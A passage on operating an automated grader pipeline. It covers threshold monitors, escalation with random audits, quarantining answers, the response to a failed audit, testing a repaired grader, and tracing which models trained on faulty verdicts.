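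Even with full feedback, the monitor cannot rule out a sudden change, because it has to release an item before it gets feedback on whether that item is wrong. Its guarantee covers the average risk of all items so far that the threshold would have accepted, including those the monitor held back. The monitor also needs a label for every item, which would remove the reason for automating the grading.

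An escalation pipeline with random audits gets part of this feedback with much less human labeling. People label the escalated items anyway, and the audit supplies labels for a sample of the rest. But the developer learns of a change after a delay, during which the pipeline may have acted on many wrong verdicts. Quarantining accepted answers until that week's audit is complete prevents those verdicts from reaching a training run.

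### After a failed audit

Before the first audit, the developer should decide what counts as a failure, such as 17 confirmed errors among 220 verdicts, and what happens next. If the grader fails, the pipeline should first stop producing training data and suspend any approvals that relied on the grader, then send every new item to human reviewers. At 14 answers an hour, reviewers would need about 700 hours to check 10,000, so most of the items will have to wait in quarantine.

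While the pipeline is stopped, the developer looks for the cause by sorting the confirmed errors by task, evaluated model, grader version and date. If all the errors come from one new type of task, the developer can restart the rest of the pipeline sooner, after a new audit that excludes that type.

The threshold then needs a new calibration set, drawn at random from all current items, not just from the escalation queue. If the grader is now wrong on 20% of all items and the target is 5%, the pipeline must escalate at least 16% by Kotte's formula, even with a perfect uncertainty score. The developer may decide to repair the grader instead.

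A repaired grader needs its own test. Saeed and colleagues accept an update to a model only if it does significantly better on new labelled items and loses no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on older ones. Otherwise, they return to the previous version. This rule guards against useless changes but can reject good ones. With the larger of their two main models, their method scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than simpler methods of updating.

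The developer also has to find out how far the bad verdicts have spread. The search starts with everything the pipeline accepted since the last audit that passed, but the fault may be older, because an audit of 220 verdicts passes about one time in ten even when the true error rate is 10%. So the developer should audit earlier batches again, working backwards until two in a row pass. At that error rate, two passes in a row would happen only about one time in a hundred.

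The developer should be able to use the approval ledger and the training records to find which models trained on each affected batch. The developer then traces the data each model wrote or labelled, the models trained on that data, and any grader built from them. Answers that no run has used can go back to quarantine for regrading. For each affected model, a person decides whether to withdraw it while the developer retrains it. The developer should also correct published scores and warn anyone who may have downloaded a faulty model.

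When the pipeline restarts, it should use a stricter threshold and a larger audit sample for the first few weeks. Saeed and colleagues likewise switch to a more cautious threshold after an alarm, and they certify a separate threshold for each new kind of data once they have labels for it. They offer no guarantee for changes the system has not yet seen.
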